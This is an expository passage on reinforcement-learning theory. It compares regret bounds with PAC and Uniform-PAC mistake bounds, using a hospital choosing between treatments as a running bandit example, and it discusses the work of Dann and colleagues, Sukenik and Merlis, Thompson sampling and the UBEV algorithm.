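Boone and Gaujal (2025) give the most detailed account in *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes*. They ran KLUCRL, a relative of UCRL2 with tighter confidence ranges. Well after the initial learning phase, it still had periods of bad play, which became longer as the run went on. They consider such periods generally inevitable, because the learner has to check that actions that look bad really are bad. They attribute the growing length to the doubling rule that UCRL2 also uses.

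For example, suppose the hospital reconsidered its choice only when the number of patients on the current treatment had doubled. If it returned to the worse treatment after a million patients, having already given it to 2,763 people, it would give it to the next 2,763 patients too. The bonus would then not reach 0.1 again until about the trillionth patient, when the hospital would give the worse treatment to 5,526 patients in a row.

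Boone and Gaujal measure the expected loss over the T steps that follow a return to bad play, late in the run. Under the doubling rule, this loss grows in proportion to T, the fastest possible rate. Their theorem covers UCRL2 and seven related algorithms, though a few require mild changes to the theorem's conditions. They propose letting the learner reconsider its policy after a much smaller increase in the count. The required increase shrinks over time, so late in the run the learner tries a neglected action at most once before choosing a policy again. With this change, KLUCRL's loss after a return to bad play grows only like log T, under some assumptions about the environment, and its worst-case regret bound stays the same. In a million-step test with three states, the new rule also reduced this loss for UCRL2 and another related algorithm.

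The new rule shortens the relapses on average but doesn't prevent them, and a plotted run of KLUCRL shows that an occasional long one is still possible. However, Boone and Gaujal find that in some environments a learner doesn't need to explore forever and can have regret that grows more slowly than log T. They describe these environments as conceptually easier to learn than bandits.

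## Can any learner stop making mistakes and keep its expected regret sublinear?

Dann and colleagues proved that no algorithm can both stop making mistakes and keep its expected regret sublinear on every two-armed bandit with rewards of 0 or 1. Doing both on a single bandit is easy. A learner that always picks arm 1 has no regret and makes no mistakes if arm 1 is better, but it makes mistakes forever if arm 2 is better. Because bandits are episodic problems, no algorithm can do both on all episodic problems either.

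Stopping mistakes while keeping expected regret sublinear is difficult because bad luck can make a learner permanently drop the best action, as can happen to a learner with no growing exploration bonus.

### One hospital, two possible worlds

Suppose the hospital has a standard treatment that cures 60% of patients and a new one that cures either 50% or 70%. Either way, each use of the worse treatment adds 0.1 to expected regret, but the hospital doesn't know which treatment is worse.

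Suppose also that in the 50% world the learner has a probability p > 0 of giving the new treatment to at most N patients over an infinite run. A PAC mistake bound of N implies this, with p at least 1 − δ, if the learner picks one treatment outright for each patient and the tolerance is below 0.1, because every use of the new treatment is then a mistake.

After T patients, the hospital has a record of who got which treatment and who recovered. The probability of a particular record is a product of two kinds of factors, the probabilities of the learner's choices and the probabilities of the outcomes. The learner's choices depend only on the earlier part of the record, so their probabilities are the same in both worlds. The outcomes of the standard treatment also have the same probabilities in both. Only the outcomes of the new treatment differ:

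- A recovery has probability 0.5 in the 50% world and 0.7 in the 70% world, which makes the record 1.4 times as likely in the 70% world.
- A failure has probability 0.5 in the 50% world and 0.3 in the 70% world, which makes the record only 0.6 times as likely in the 70% world.

A record with at most N patients on the new treatment is at least 0.6^N times as likely in the 70% world as in the 50% world, the worst case being N patients for whom the treatment always fails. Adding up the probabilities of all such records shows that, in the 70% world, the learner has a probability of at least 0.6^N · p of giving the new treatment to at most N of the first T patients. This lower bound does not depend on T, so it also holds for the unlimited run.

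In those runs, everyone except at most N patients gets the standard treatment, which is the wrong one in the 70% world. Hence, in that world,

expected R(T) ≥ 0.1 · (T − N) · 0.6^N · p.

The right-hand side grows in proportion to T, so if the learner's expected regret is sublinear in the 70% world, p must be zero for every N. The learner must therefore give the new treatment to infinitely many patients in the 50% world, with probability 1.

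Dann and colleagues prove this for any α between 0 and 1/2. Their standard treatment cures a share 1/2 + α/2 of patients, and the new one cures either 1/2 or 1/2 + α. The factor 0.6 becomes 1 − 2α and the loss per patient becomes α/2, so the example above has α = 0.2. The printed proof has some errors that don't affect the result. It limits how much more likely a record can be in the 50% world to (1 + 2α)^N, but the correct limit is 1/(1 − 2α)^N. In the example, a single failure is 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67, times as likely in the 50% world, which exceeds the printed limit of 1.4. The proof also divides an infinitely long record's probability in one world by its probability in the other, and both are zero. Working with T patients at a time avoids this.

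### The guaranteed loss is tiny

The linear term is enough to prove the theorem, but it is negligible in practice unless N is very small. Here is its size when p is 95%:

| Limit N on uses of the new treatment | 0.6^N | Guaranteed average loss per patient in the 70% world | Patients needed to lose one recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.0006 | about 1,700 |
| 50 | 8 × 10⁻¹² | 8 × 10⁻¹³ | about 10¹² |
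| 100 | 7 × 10⁻²³ | 6 × 10⁻²⁴ | about 10²³ |

Actual learners can lose far more than this minimum. Suppose the hospital tries each treatment on 100 patients and then permanently adopts the one with more recoveries. In the 50% world, it drops the new treatment after this trial in more than 90% of runs. In the 70% world, it wrongly adopts the standard treatment in about 7% of runs, so its expected regret grows by about 0.007 per patient forever.

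The minimum is so low because it is for the case where none of the N patients on the new treatment recover. If 50 out of 100 recover, the record is about one six-thousandth as likely in the 70% world as in the 50% world, a far larger fraction than 0.6^100. A learner can make the chance of permanent error very small, but not zero, by collecting more data before it stops.

### How often the worse treatment must recur

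The same inequality shows that the number of tries has to keep growing. Suppose the hospital's expected regret in the 70% world is at most √T, or 1,000 after a million patients. Suppose also that in at least half of its runs in the 50% world, it gave the new treatment to seven or fewer of the first million patients. Its expected regret in the 70% world would then be about 1,400, which is over the limit. So in more than half of the runs in the 50% world, at least eight patients must get the new treatment. For a trillion patients, the same calculation gives a minimum of 22.

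Lai and Robbins found the exact long-run rate in 1985. Their result applies to consistent algorithms, which *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) defines as those whose regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T on every problem in the class. This is stricter than sublinear regret, since a regret of √T does not qualify. In the form that *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) gives, the expected number of times a consistent learner tries a worse arm in T episodes is at least

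(1/D + o(1)) · ln T,

where o(1) stands for a term that tends to zero as T grows. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly outcomes from the worse arm provide evidence that it isn't as good as the best one. If the worse treatment cures a share q of patients and the best cures a share b, then

D = q ln(q/b) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − b)).

For cure rates of 50% and 60%, D is about 0.0204, so the long-run minimum is about 49 ln T. That is roughly 680 patients in the first million and 1,010 in the first billion. UCB's rate of 200 ln T is about four times as high.

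These figures leave out the o(1) term, so they describe the long run and aren't strict limits for the first million patients. If the worse treatment cured 59%, the formula would give about 33,000 wrong choices among the first 1,000 patients, which is impossible. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) notes that the bound is not very informative over a limited time when arms are this close.

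The treatment that cures nobody shows where the logarithm comes from. Its D is about 0.92, so the learner tries it about 15 times in the first million patients. If it actually cured 60% of patients, the chance of 15 failures in a row would be 0.4^15, or about one in a million. For a billion patients, the chance of wrongly dismissing such a treatment has to be about one in a billion, which takes 23 failures in a row. A consistent learner therefore keeps returning even to a useless treatment, though very rarely.

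Lai and Robbins bound the average number of tries. The theorem of Dann and colleagues assumes only sublinear regret and shows that the tries continue forever with probability 1, but it doesn't give a rate.

### Counting policies instead of treatments

Sukenik and Merlis (2026) argue in *Expected Sample Complexity in Multi-Armed Bandits* that the theorem assumes deterministic policies. They show that a randomised learner can have both sublinear expected regret and finitely many mistakes if a mistake is defined as a bad policy rather than a bad choice of treatment.

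Here, a policy for a patient is the set of probabilities with which the learner will pick each treatment, given the record so far. In the 50% world, a policy with a 5% chance of picking the new treatment has a gap of 0.005. This is below a tolerance of 0.01, so the policy doesn't count as a mistake, even if the patient gets the new treatment.

Sukenik and Merlis study the mistake count N_ε averaged over all runs. They call a learner ε-ACE, for "approximately correct in expectation", if this average is finite on a given problem, and U-ACE if it is finite for every ε > 0. They want to remove a weakness of PAC guarantees, which allow infinitely many mistakes in a fraction δ of runs. If the average is finite, the probability of infinitely many mistakes is zero, so a U-ACE learner's policy gap tends to zero with probability 1.

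Such a learner also has a weak form of PAC mistake bound. If it makes m mistakes on average, at most a fraction δ of runs can have more than m/δ mistakes. This limit is finite, though it grows with 1/δ, much faster than the log(1/δ) in the definition of Dann and colleagues. If the average is at most C/ε for every ε, expected regret is also at most on the order of C ln T. If a learner of this kind exists, these two bounds together contradict the 2017 theorem as worded.

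For every deterministic learner, there is a bandit with rewards of 0 or 1 on which the expected number of mistakes is infinite. If ε is smaller than the smallest nonzero gap, the learner's mistakes are exactly its wrong choices. Each wrong choice adds at most 1 to the regret, so the expected number of mistakes is at least the expected regret. If the learner is consistent, then by the Lai and Robbins bound its expected regret tends to infinity on any bandit that has a worse arm and whose best arm sometimes gives a reward of 0. If it isn't consistent, then by definition there is a bandit on which its expected regret keeps reaching at least a fixed positive multiple of some positive power of T, so the regret is unbounded there too.

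This also covers deterministic learners that eventually commit to one arm. If a clinical trial recommends the worse treatment in 5% of runs, each of those runs has infinitely many mistakes, so the average number of mistakes over all runs is infinite.

### What Thompson sampling achieves

Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, is the bandit version of the posterior sampling that Goo and Hong analysed. In the variant that Sukenik and Merlis study, the learner draws a random number for each arm from a normal distribution centred close to the arm's observed average, with variance 1/(n + 1) after n tries of that arm. It then picks the arm with the highest number. As n grows, the learner becomes less likely to pick a worse arm, but the probability never reaches zero.

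Sukenik and Merlis prove that this learner is U-ACE on every bandit with rewards between 0 and 1. For K arms, the average number of mistakes is at most of the order of

(K/ε) · Σ (1/Δ_a) · ln(3KΔ_a/ε),

where Δ_a is the gap of arm a and the sum covers arms with a gap of at least ε/K. In the 50% world, this is about (20/ε) · ln(0.6/ε), times a constant. The constant in the proof is large. Two of the proof's three terms alone come to about 44,000 mistakes at a tolerance of 0.05. Thompson sampling also has near-optimal expected regret, so it is a counterexample to the 2017 theorem if mistakes are counted by policy.

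In a rough calculation that treats the standard treatment's cure rate as known, the number of mistakes is very different from the number of patients who get the worse treatment. At a tolerance of 0.001, a policy is a mistake if it has more than a 1% chance of giving a patient the worse treatment. About 16,000 patients are treated under such policies, and roughly 550 of them get the worse treatment. At a tolerance of 0.0001, about 180,000 patients are treated under mistaken policies, and about 950 of them get the worse treatment. Among the first million patients, about 1,300 get the worse treatment, more than half of them under policies that are not mistakes at a tolerance of 0.001.

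These numbers keep growing with T. *MINTS* (2026) analyses a related sampling method and shows that, with probability 1, the number of times it tries a worse arm with gap Δ grows in the long run no faster than (2/Δ²) ln T. For the hospital, this bound is 200 ln T, the same rate as UCB's.

### A learner that knows the tolerance

Sukenik and Merlis also design a learner that is given a tolerance ε in advance. It first tries all remaining arms equally often and drops an arm when its observed average falls far enough below the best one. This phase ends when one arm is left or the estimates are precise enough for ε. From then on, the learner picks an arm at random with probability ε/4 and otherwise picks the arm with the best observed average, including arms it dropped earlier.

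The random choices add at most ε/4 to the policy gap, so they alone cannot make a policy count as a mistake. They also let the learner recover if it dropped the best arm by bad luck. The probability that it still favours a bad arm falls exponentially with time, so the average number of further mistakes is finite.

On a fixed problem, the average mistake count grows only like ln(1/ε) as the tolerance ε shrinks. But the thresholds are very cautious. In the 50% world with ε at 0.05, the hospital would give each treatment to about 60,000 patients before dropping the new one. After that, 0.6% of patients would still get the new treatment at random, so expected regret would keep growing by about 625 per million patients forever. This learner has a finite mistake count but not sublinear regret, so it does not contradict the 2017 theorem, although Thompson sampling does.

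Sukenik and Merlis prove three lower bounds on the average number of mistakes:

- For any learner, even one that knows ε, some problem with K arms requires a number of the order of K/ε². With the constant in the proof, this comes to less than one mistake for two arms and a gap of 0.1, so the bound is informative only about the rate.
- A consistent U-ACE learner needs at least about 3/(8Δε) mistakes for each worse arm, at some arbitrarily small tolerances, if all average rewards lie between 1/4 and 3/4. In the 50% world this is 3.75/ε, or 3,750 if it applies at a tolerance of 0.001.
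- Without consistency, a U-ACE learner still has some problem with two arms on which its mistakes don't stay within any fixed multiple of 1/ε^a, for any power a below 1.

On a fixed problem, a learner that knows the tolerance ε can limit its mistakes to a number that grows like ln(1/ε), while a consistent U-ACE learner must make a number that grows like 1/ε. This is because regret equals the mistake count added up over all tolerances. Lai and Robbins showed that regret must keep growing, so the counts at small tolerances have to be large. Sukenik and Merlis report that AI tools helped derive some of the lower bounds and that they checked these proofs line by line.

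### Infinitely many patients still get the worse treatment

The 2017 proof's comparison of records also works for randomised learners. It requires the learner's choices to have the same probabilities in both worlds after the same record, but those probabilities can be 0, 1 or anything in between. A randomised learner with sublinear expected regret in the 70% world must therefore also give the new treatment to infinitely many patients in the 50% world, with probability 1. Sukenik and Merlis write that the proof's methods do not apply to randomised policies, but this is true only of its last step.

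Infinitely many wrong treatments do not imply infinitely many mistakes. The hospital that erred with probability 1/k made only finitely many mistakes, even though it gave infinitely many wrong treatments.

Sukenik and Merlis use a similar result for one of their lower bounds. They compare two worlds in which arm 1 gives a reward 50% of the time, while arm 2 gives one 25% of the time in one world and 75% in the other. They prove that if a learner tries arm 2 infinitely often with probability 1 in the 75% world, it also does so in the 25% world. Every U-ACE learner meets this condition because its policy gap tends to zero in the 75% world, so it picks the worse arm infinitely often in the 25% world.

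*Small steps no more* (2025), a paper on gradient methods, shows the same behaviour in a simpler learner, which keeps a score for each action, turns the scores into probabilities, and adjusts the scores after every reward. The paper proves that if no two actions have the same average reward, the probability of the best action tends to 1 with probability 1. With two actions, the learner still takes the worse one infinitely often. Its adjustments become smaller as it becomes more certain, so the probability of the worse action falls too slowly for the learner to stop choosing it. In general, a learner takes an action infinitely often exactly when the probabilities it gives that action over time add up to infinity.

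Whether Thompson sampling contradicts the 2017 theorem depends on when the gap is calculated. Dann and colleagues define a policy as a rule that names one action for each state and step, and Thompson sampling draws such a rule at random before each episode. If the gap is calculated for the rule it drew, the theorem holds and the learner makes infinitely many mistakes at small tolerances, but if the gap is averaged over the possible rules before the draw, the same learner treating the same patients makes finitely many.

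Sukenik and Merlis accept that counting the actions taken is equally meaningful, but they prefer to count policies because this leads to stronger guarantees. A small policy gap helps a patient who arrives late, because it means a small chance of the worse treatment. But a finite policy count does not limit how many patients get that treatment in total.

### Endless exploration or a chance of permanent error

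If mistakes are counted by the treatments given, randomising does not let the hospital avoid the choice. Either it keeps giving patients the new treatment forever in the 50% world, or it has some chance of stopping there. If it might stop there, it might also stop in the 70% world, where it would then be wrong forever.

A hospital that is willing to stop exploring can choose a limit δ on the chance of permanent error. This is compatible with a high-probability regret bound, which does not limit regret in a fraction δ of runs, but not with sublinear expected regret. A Uniform-PAC guarantee also allows failure with probability δ.

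Making δ very small requires fairly few extra patients to try the new treatment. Suppose that whenever the new treatment is better than the standard one, however slightly, the hospital wants the chance of permanently dropping it to be at most δ. An inequality that Sukenik and Merlis use in their proofs implies that, for small δ, a hospital that reliably drops the new treatment in the 50% world must first try it on at least about 49 ln(1/δ) patients on average. This is roughly 680 patients for a chance of one in a million and 1,010 for one in a billion. The Lai and Robbins bound gives the same numbers for a million and a billion patients, because keeping regret low over T patients requires a chance of error of about 1/T.

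A learner that explores forever can't stay wrong permanently, but it can still be wrong for a very long time. *Small steps no more* reports simulations with four actions and several learning rates. A larger rate makes the learner adjust its scores more strongly after each reward. At a rate of 1,000, three of ten runs were still far from the best action after a million steps, although the proof guarantees that they eventually reach it. At a rate of 100, one of ten runs was still far from it, and at rates of 1 and 10 all runs converged quickly.

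A hospital treats a finite number of patients. If it expects to treat a million, it can stop exploring when the chance of settling permanently on the worse treatment is one in a million. If the treatments' recovery rates differ by 0.1, that error would reduce recoveries by at most 0.1 on average over all runs. In the rare run where it happens, however, nearly every patient gets the worse treatment, and the hospital loses up to 100,000 recoveries.

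## Can a regret bound and a mistake bound be converted into each other?

A PAC mistake bound limits how often the gap exceeds a chosen tolerance ε, but not how often smaller gaps occur. Suppose the hospital sets ε at 0.05 and has three treatments, which cure 60%, 59% and 50% of patients. If it gives the 50% treatment to the first 1,000 patients and the 59% treatment to everyone after them, it makes 1,000 mistakes. But its regret keeps growing forever, by an average of one recovery for every hundred later patients.

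Dann and colleagues point out that a learner can have a gap above ε/2 in every episode and still satisfy a PAC bound for ε. Many PAC algorithms behave this way because they stop learning once they find a policy they judge to be ε-optimal. Dann and colleagues list six that need to know ε in advance and eventually stop improving, including those of Strehl and Littman, Szita and Szepesvári, and Lattimore and Hutter.

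The proofs are easier if the learner ignores new data after a fixed number of observations. Any estimate can be wrong by chance, and the proof must keep the total probability of a misleading estimate below δ, which is easier when there are only finitely many estimates. Removing this stopping rule doesn't solve the problem, because these algorithms' confidence ranges are only wide enough for a finite number of updates and eventually fail if the updates never end.

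### Linear regret despite a mistake bound

Dann and colleagues use a learner of this kind to show that a PAC mistake bound doesn't imply sublinear regret. Let N be the number of mistakes that the bound allows. The learner uses a policy with the largest possible gap, H, in the first N episodes and a policy with a gap of exactly ε in every later episode. A gap of ε doesn't exceed the tolerance, so the learner makes only the N mistakes it is allowed. After T episodes, with T at least N, its regret is

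R(T) = NH + ε(T − N),

which grows in proportion to T. The PAC bound also lets the learner use the worst policy forever in a fraction δ of runs, and its regret in those runs is HT.

A mistake bound can still give a useful regret bound for a particular T. Suppose the allowed number of mistakes is C/ε², where C doesn't depend on ε. The regret of the same learner is then

R(T) = εT + C(H − ε)/ε².

Take H = 1, C = 1 and ε = 0.1. The learner has a gap of 1 in the first 100 episodes and 0.1 in each episode after that, so its regret is 0.1T + 90 from the hundredth episode on. Dann and colleagues compare this regret with T^(2/3):

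| Episodes T | Regret R(T) | T^(2/3) | R(T) / T^(2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 21.5 | 4.64 |
| 900 | 180 | 93.2 | 1.93 |
| 1,800 | 270 | 148 | 1.82 |
| 10,000 | 1,090 | 464 | 2.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,090 | 10,000 | 10.0 |

The ratio in the last column is lowest at T = 1,800. In general, setting its derivative to zero gives

T = 2C(H − ε)/ε³.

The printed proof leaves out the factor of 2, which would put the minimum at 900, but its conclusion still holds. At the true minimum the ratio is 1.5 · (2C(H − ε))^(1/3), which is at least 1.5 · (CH)^(1/3) whenever ε is at most H/2, so choosing a smaller tolerance can't bring this learner's regret below the order of T^(2/3).

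Someone who knows T beforehand can achieve that rate. Mistakes cost at most H each and other episodes at most ε each, so with probability at least 1 − δ

R(T) ≤ CH/ε² + εT.

For a million episodes, with C and H still equal to 1, a tolerance of 0.1 limits regret to 100,100. The best tolerance, about 0.0126, limits it to about 18,900. Algorithms designed to keep regret low usually achieve a rate of √T, which is only 1,000 here, ignoring constants and logarithms. A learner tuned for a million episodes can also keep losing 0.0126 per episode after the millionth.

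*Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin et al., 2018) gives a similar rule for a learner that first finds an ε-optimal policy and then uses it from then on. If the search takes a number of steps proportional to 1/ε^β, the best choice of ε gives regret of order T^(β/(1+β)), where T counts steps instead of episodes. The exponent is again 2/3 when β = 2, and it is 4/5 for Delayed Q-learning, an older algorithm with β = 4.

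### High probability and expectation

A regret bound that holds with high probability doesn't imply one that holds on average. Dann and colleagues prove this with a learner that makes a single random choice before the first episode. With probability δ it always uses a policy with gap ε, and otherwise it always uses the best policy. Its regret is zero at every T with probability 1 − δ, so it satisfies any uniform high-probability regret bound. But its expected regret is δεT, which is linear in T.

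With a gap of 0.1 and δ at 5%, the expected regret after a million patients is 5,000. No single run has a regret near that figure, because 95% of runs have zero regret and the other 5% have a regret of 100,000. If δ is fixed and runs continue indefinitely, the rare bad runs eventually account for most of the average regret.

The opposite conversion, from a bound on expected regret to one that holds with high probability, is possible but has two drawbacks. If expected regret after T patients is at most 1,000, then by Markov's inequality regret exceeds 20,000 in at most 5% of runs. This limit applies to only one T at a time. Like the mistake limit derived from an average count, it grows with 1/δ, which is too fast to meet the definition of Dann and colleagues.

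### Drawing one policy at random

A growing regret bound doesn't limit the number of mistakes in an unlimited run, as in the example of the hospitals that err on a schedule. But it can provide the other kind of PAC guarantee, in which the learner stops and outputs one policy. Jin and colleagues describe the standard method, in which the learner runs for T episodes, records its T policies and draws one uniformly at random. The expected gap of the drawn policy is the average of the T gaps, R(T)/T.

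Suppose regret is at most 10√T, which is 10,000 after a million episodes. At most 10,000/0.1 = 100,000 of the million policies can then have a gap above 0.1, because more would push the regret above 10,000. A policy drawn uniformly at random from the million therefore has a gap above 0.1 with probability at most 10%. If the regret bound can fail with probability δ, this probability is at most 10% + δ.

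The learner draws at random from all its policies because the latest one may be bad. In the hospital that errs at the perfect squares, the millionth patient gets the worse treatment, since a million is 1,000². If the learner kept its latest policy at that point, every later patient would get that treatment too, whereas a random draw would pick it with a probability of only 0.1%. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) explains the method by saying that the most recent policy improves as the run goes on, but a regret bound doesn't guarantee this.

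The same paper argues that the method has no straightforward equivalent for learners that get no resets. In an episodic problem, every policy gets a complete run of the task. Without resets, a policy can earn a lot over a short stretch and still be poor in the long run, and nobody can fix in advance how many steps the learner needs to find a policy that is good in the long run.

### What a reliable draw costs

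Drawing a policy at random from a single run takes many episodes if the risk of failure must be very low. Tirinzoni, Al-Marjani and Kaufmann (2022), in *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning*, note that the average regret has to fall to εδ before the drawn policy is within ε of optimal with probability 1 − δ. With regret of 10√T, this takes 100/(ε²δ²) episodes. For ε = 0.1, that is a million episodes for a 10% risk and a hundred million for a 1% risk.

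*Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) describes a method that needs fewer episodes. The learner makes several shorter runs, draws one policy from each and tests them all. In the same example, a run of 160,000 episodes yields a policy within 0.05 of optimal with probability at least one half, so eight independent runs all fail with probability at most 1 in 256, or about 0.4%. Testing each of the eight policies for about 6,300 episodes measures all eight values to within 0.025, except with probability 0.6%. The policy with the best test result is then within 0.1 of optimal with probability of about 99%, after a total of 1.33 million episodes instead of a hundred million.

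In their October 2026 paper, Zamir and colleagues apply this method to their expected regret bound. The resulting algorithm takes on the order of H³SA log(1/δ)/ε² episodes to find an ε-optimal policy, provided ε is small enough and δ is not extremely small. They believe it is the first algorithm to match the known lower bound up to a constant factor in that range.

All of these calculations need a regret bound that the learner can evaluate, because it has to know when to stop. A worst-case bound depends only on known quantities such as S, A and H. Bounds for a fixed problem can be much smaller, but they depend on the gaps between actions, which the learner doesn't know. Tirinzoni and colleagues construct a problem with many optimal actions, where average regret becomes small after a number of episodes that grows only with the logarithm of SAH. But any algorithm guaranteed to output an ε-optimal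 policy on every problem needs a number of episodes proportional to SA on this problem. The learner soon behaves well because good actions are easy to find, but it doesn't yet have enough evidence to certify that its policy is good.

### Stopping or continuing to learn

Drawing a policy helps someone who wants to stop learning and use one policy from then on. In the example with a regret of 10√T, if a hospital stops learning after a million patients and treats everyone after that with the drawn policy, there is at least a 90% chance that this policy's gap is at most 0.1. If it is, no later patient adds a mistake at that tolerance, so the total number of mistakes is finite.

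Stopping also means that the losses no longer shrink. The drawn policy can have an expected gap of 0.01, so each further million patients can add 10,000 to the expected regret. If the learner had kept running, its regret bound would have risen by only about 4,100 over the second million, from 10,000 to 14,142. But a learner that keeps running has no finite limit on its mistakes, and the guarantee for the drawn policy doesn't cover what the original learner does at patient 1,000,001.

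The hospital could also draw again from the million recorded policies for each new patient. The gap averaged over the draw is then at most 0.01 for each patient, so no treatment counts as a mistake at a tolerance of 0.1. Up to 10% of patients could still be treated under a policy whose own gap is above 0.1, and these bad treatments can continue for as long as the hospital operates. If the hospital instead drew once and kept that policy, there would be up to a 10% chance that every later patient was treated under such a policy.

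### Two meanings of "converted"

Steier writes that sufficiently tight regret analyses "can be converted back to PAC guarantees" and describes the link between the two as bidirectional. This is right for PAC in Steier's sense, where the learner outputs one policy. The regret bound doesn't have to be tight, since any sublinear bound eventually makes the average gap small.

However, the remark follows a statement about Uniform-PAC, which Steier defines by the number of bad episodes. A regret bound that keeps growing, however tight, cannot be converted into a limit on that number. Steier also presents Uniform-PAC as a stronger form of ordinary PAC that covers every ε at once, although only the Uniform-PAC definition counts mistakes. A reader could easily conclude that a learner with low regret will eventually stop making large mistakes.

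Dann and colleagues warned about a similar confusion in 2017. They noted that Jaksch and colleagues' bound on UCRL2's average regret per step looks like a PAC bound but doesn't hold over infinitely many steps.

A mistake bound can also provide a policy to deploy. If at most 1,000 episodes are ever mistakes, a policy drawn at random from the first 100,000 episodes is a mistake with probability at most 1%, plus the probability δ that the mistake bound fails. The table includes this conversion and Uniform-PAC, which Dann and colleagues proved implies both a mistake bound for every ε and sublinear regret with high probability. "No" means some learner satisfies the guarantee on the left but not the one at the top.

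| Guarantee | PAC mistake bound for one ε | Sublinear regret with high probability | Sublinear expected regret | One near-optimal policy to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC mistake bound for one ε | – | No | No | Yes, within that ε |
| Uniform high-probability regret bound that is sublinear but keeps growing | No | – | No | Yes |
| Expected regret bound that is sublinear but keeps growing | No | Yes, for one T at a time | – | Yes |
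| Uniform-PAC | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

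## Can one guarantee limit mistakes of every size?

Dann and colleagues designed Uniform-PAC to limit the number of ε-mistakes at every tolerance ε at once. A learner is Uniform-PAC for a failure probability δ if there is a limit F(ε) such that

P(N_ε > F(ε) for some ε > 0) ≤ δ.

The limit F(ε) can depend on S, A, H, 1/ε and log(1/δ), but only polynomially. For example, if δ is 5% and F(ε) is 100/ε², then in at least 95% of runs, at most 10,000 episodes have a gap above 0.1, at most a million have a gap above 0.01, and the corresponding limit holds for every smaller tolerance.

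Uniform-PAC places "for some ε" inside the probability, so one failure probability covers every tolerance. If that probability is 5%, at most 5% of runs exceed the limit at one or more tolerances. With a separate PAC bound for each tolerance, 5% of runs could exceed the limit at 0.1 and a different 5% could exceed it at 0.01, so across all tolerances every run might exceed it somewhere. A uniform regret bound similarly uses one failure probability for every number of episodes T.

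A PAC bound for a single ε also limits mistakes at every larger ε. An episode with a gap above 0.2 also has a gap above 0.1, so a limit of 1,000 mistakes at 0.1 applies at 0.2 as well. Steier writes that an algorithm with such a bound can behave arbitrarily at other values of ε, but this is true only of smaller values.

### Convergence, and a PAC bound at every tolerance

Dann and colleagues prove that a Uniform-PAC learner converges to optimal policies, has a PAC mistake bound F(ε) for every ε, and has regret of order √T. They assume that F(ε) grows no faster than C₁/ε + C₂/ε², up to logarithmic factors, where C₁ and C₂ do not depend on ε.

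With probability at least 1 − δ, the bounds F(ε) hold for every tolerance ε > 0 at once. The learner then makes only finitely many ε-mistakes at each tolerance, so its gaps tend to zero by the definition of a limit.

The PAC bound is even simpler to prove. At most a fraction δ of runs exceed the limit at some tolerance, and these include every run that exceeds it at 0.1. The same F therefore works as a PAC bound at each tolerance, and the learner doesn't need to know which tolerance matters. A hospital could decide years later that it cares about gaps of 0.02 rather than 0.1, and the guarantee would already cover them.

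### Regret as an area

To bound the regret, we can draw each of the first T episodes as a bar of width 1 whose height is its optimality gap, and sort the bars from tallest to shortest. Their total area is the regret. Their combined width at height ε is the number of episodes with a gap above ε. That width is at most T, because there are only T bars, and at most F(ε) in a run where the limits hold.

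F(ε) is the smaller limit for large gaps and T is the smaller one for small gaps. They are equal at some height ε_min, so

R(T) ≤ T · ε_min + ∫ F(ε) dε, with the integral running from ε_min to H.

The first term is a rectangle of width T and height ε_min. The integral is the area above it.

With F(ε) = 100/ε², H = 1 and a million episodes, the two limits meet at ε_min = 0.01, because 100/0.01² is a million. The rectangle has an area of 10,000, and the integral is 100 × (1/0.01 − 1) = 9,900. Regret is therefore at most 19,900, compared with a trivial limit of a million. For any T above 100, the same calculation gives a limit of 20√T − 100.

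A learner can come very close to this limit. Suppose its gap is 1 in each of the first 100 episodes and 10/√k in each later episode k. It makes at most 100/ε² mistakes at every tolerance ε, and its regret after a million episodes is about 19,900. This mistake bound alone therefore cannot imply a substantially better regret bound.

A PAC bound for one tolerance gives a much weaker regret bound. With the same limit of 100/ε² mistakes and a million episodes, the best tolerance is about 0.058, which limits regret to about 88,000. That tolerance is also the best choice for only one value of T, whereas the Uniform-PAC learner satisfies its regret bound at every T in the same runs.

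In general, Dann and colleagues convert a Uniform-PAC bound into a high-probability regret bound of order √(C₂T) + max(C₁, C₂), up to logarithms. They conclude that in episodic problems an algorithm with the best possible Uniform-PAC bound also has the best possible high-probability regret. The conversion doesn't bound expected regret.

### UBEV and the bonus that doesn't watch the clock

The usual optimistic algorithms are not Uniform-PAC, because the log T in their bonus makes them keep retrying neglected actions. Dann and colleagues therefore built a new algorithm, UBEV ("upper bounding the expected next state value").

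For each action in each state, at each step t of the episode, UBEV records how often it has tried the action (n), the total reward it received, and how often each next state followed. Before every episode it uses these records to plan backwards from the last step to the first:

1. It computes a confidence width, φ = √((2 ln ln n + ln(18SAH/δ)) / n). For n below 3, ln ln n counts as zero.
2. It adds φ to the action's observed average reward, up to the maximum reward of 1.
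3. It averages the optimistic values of the next states it has seen follow the action, and adds (H − t)φ. The multiplier is H − t because each of the remaining steps can be worth up to 1. The result can't exceed the highest optimistic value of any next state.
4. It adds the results of steps 2 and 3 to get the action's optimistic value. In each state it picks the action with the highest value, and uses that value when it plans the step before.

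UBEV then follows this plan for one episode, updates its records and plans again, without waiting for a count to double as UCRL2 does.

φ doesn't depend on the number of episodes played. If the hospital stops using a treatment, n and φ stay the same, whereas UCB's bonus keeps growing. In a problem with several steps, an action's value can still change while nobody tries it, because the learner may find out more about the states it leads to, but the action's own bonus doesn't grow.

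The width needs some logarithmic factor because the range has to contain the true value after every trial, and the number of trials is unlimited. The designers could allow a failure probability of δ/n² at the nth trial, since these probabilities add up to a fixed multiple of δ. This gives a width of order √(ln n / n). Dann and colleagues point out that such a width would already be enough for Uniform-PAC, though they knew of no reinforcement-learning algorithm that used one.

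A double logarithm makes the range even tighter. The average over 1,000 patients can't differ much from the average over 1,010, so a proof can group trials together and allow for one failure each time n doubles. There are only about log₂ n doublings up to trial n, and the logarithm of that number grows like ln ln n, which is about 2.6 for a million trials and 3.3 for a trillion. The law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far running averages stray from their mean, shows that no range valid at every n can shrink faster. Bandit researchers had already used such ranges, and Dann and colleagues believed they were the first to use them for reinforcement learning more broadly.

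### At most about 4,050 wrong treatments, ever

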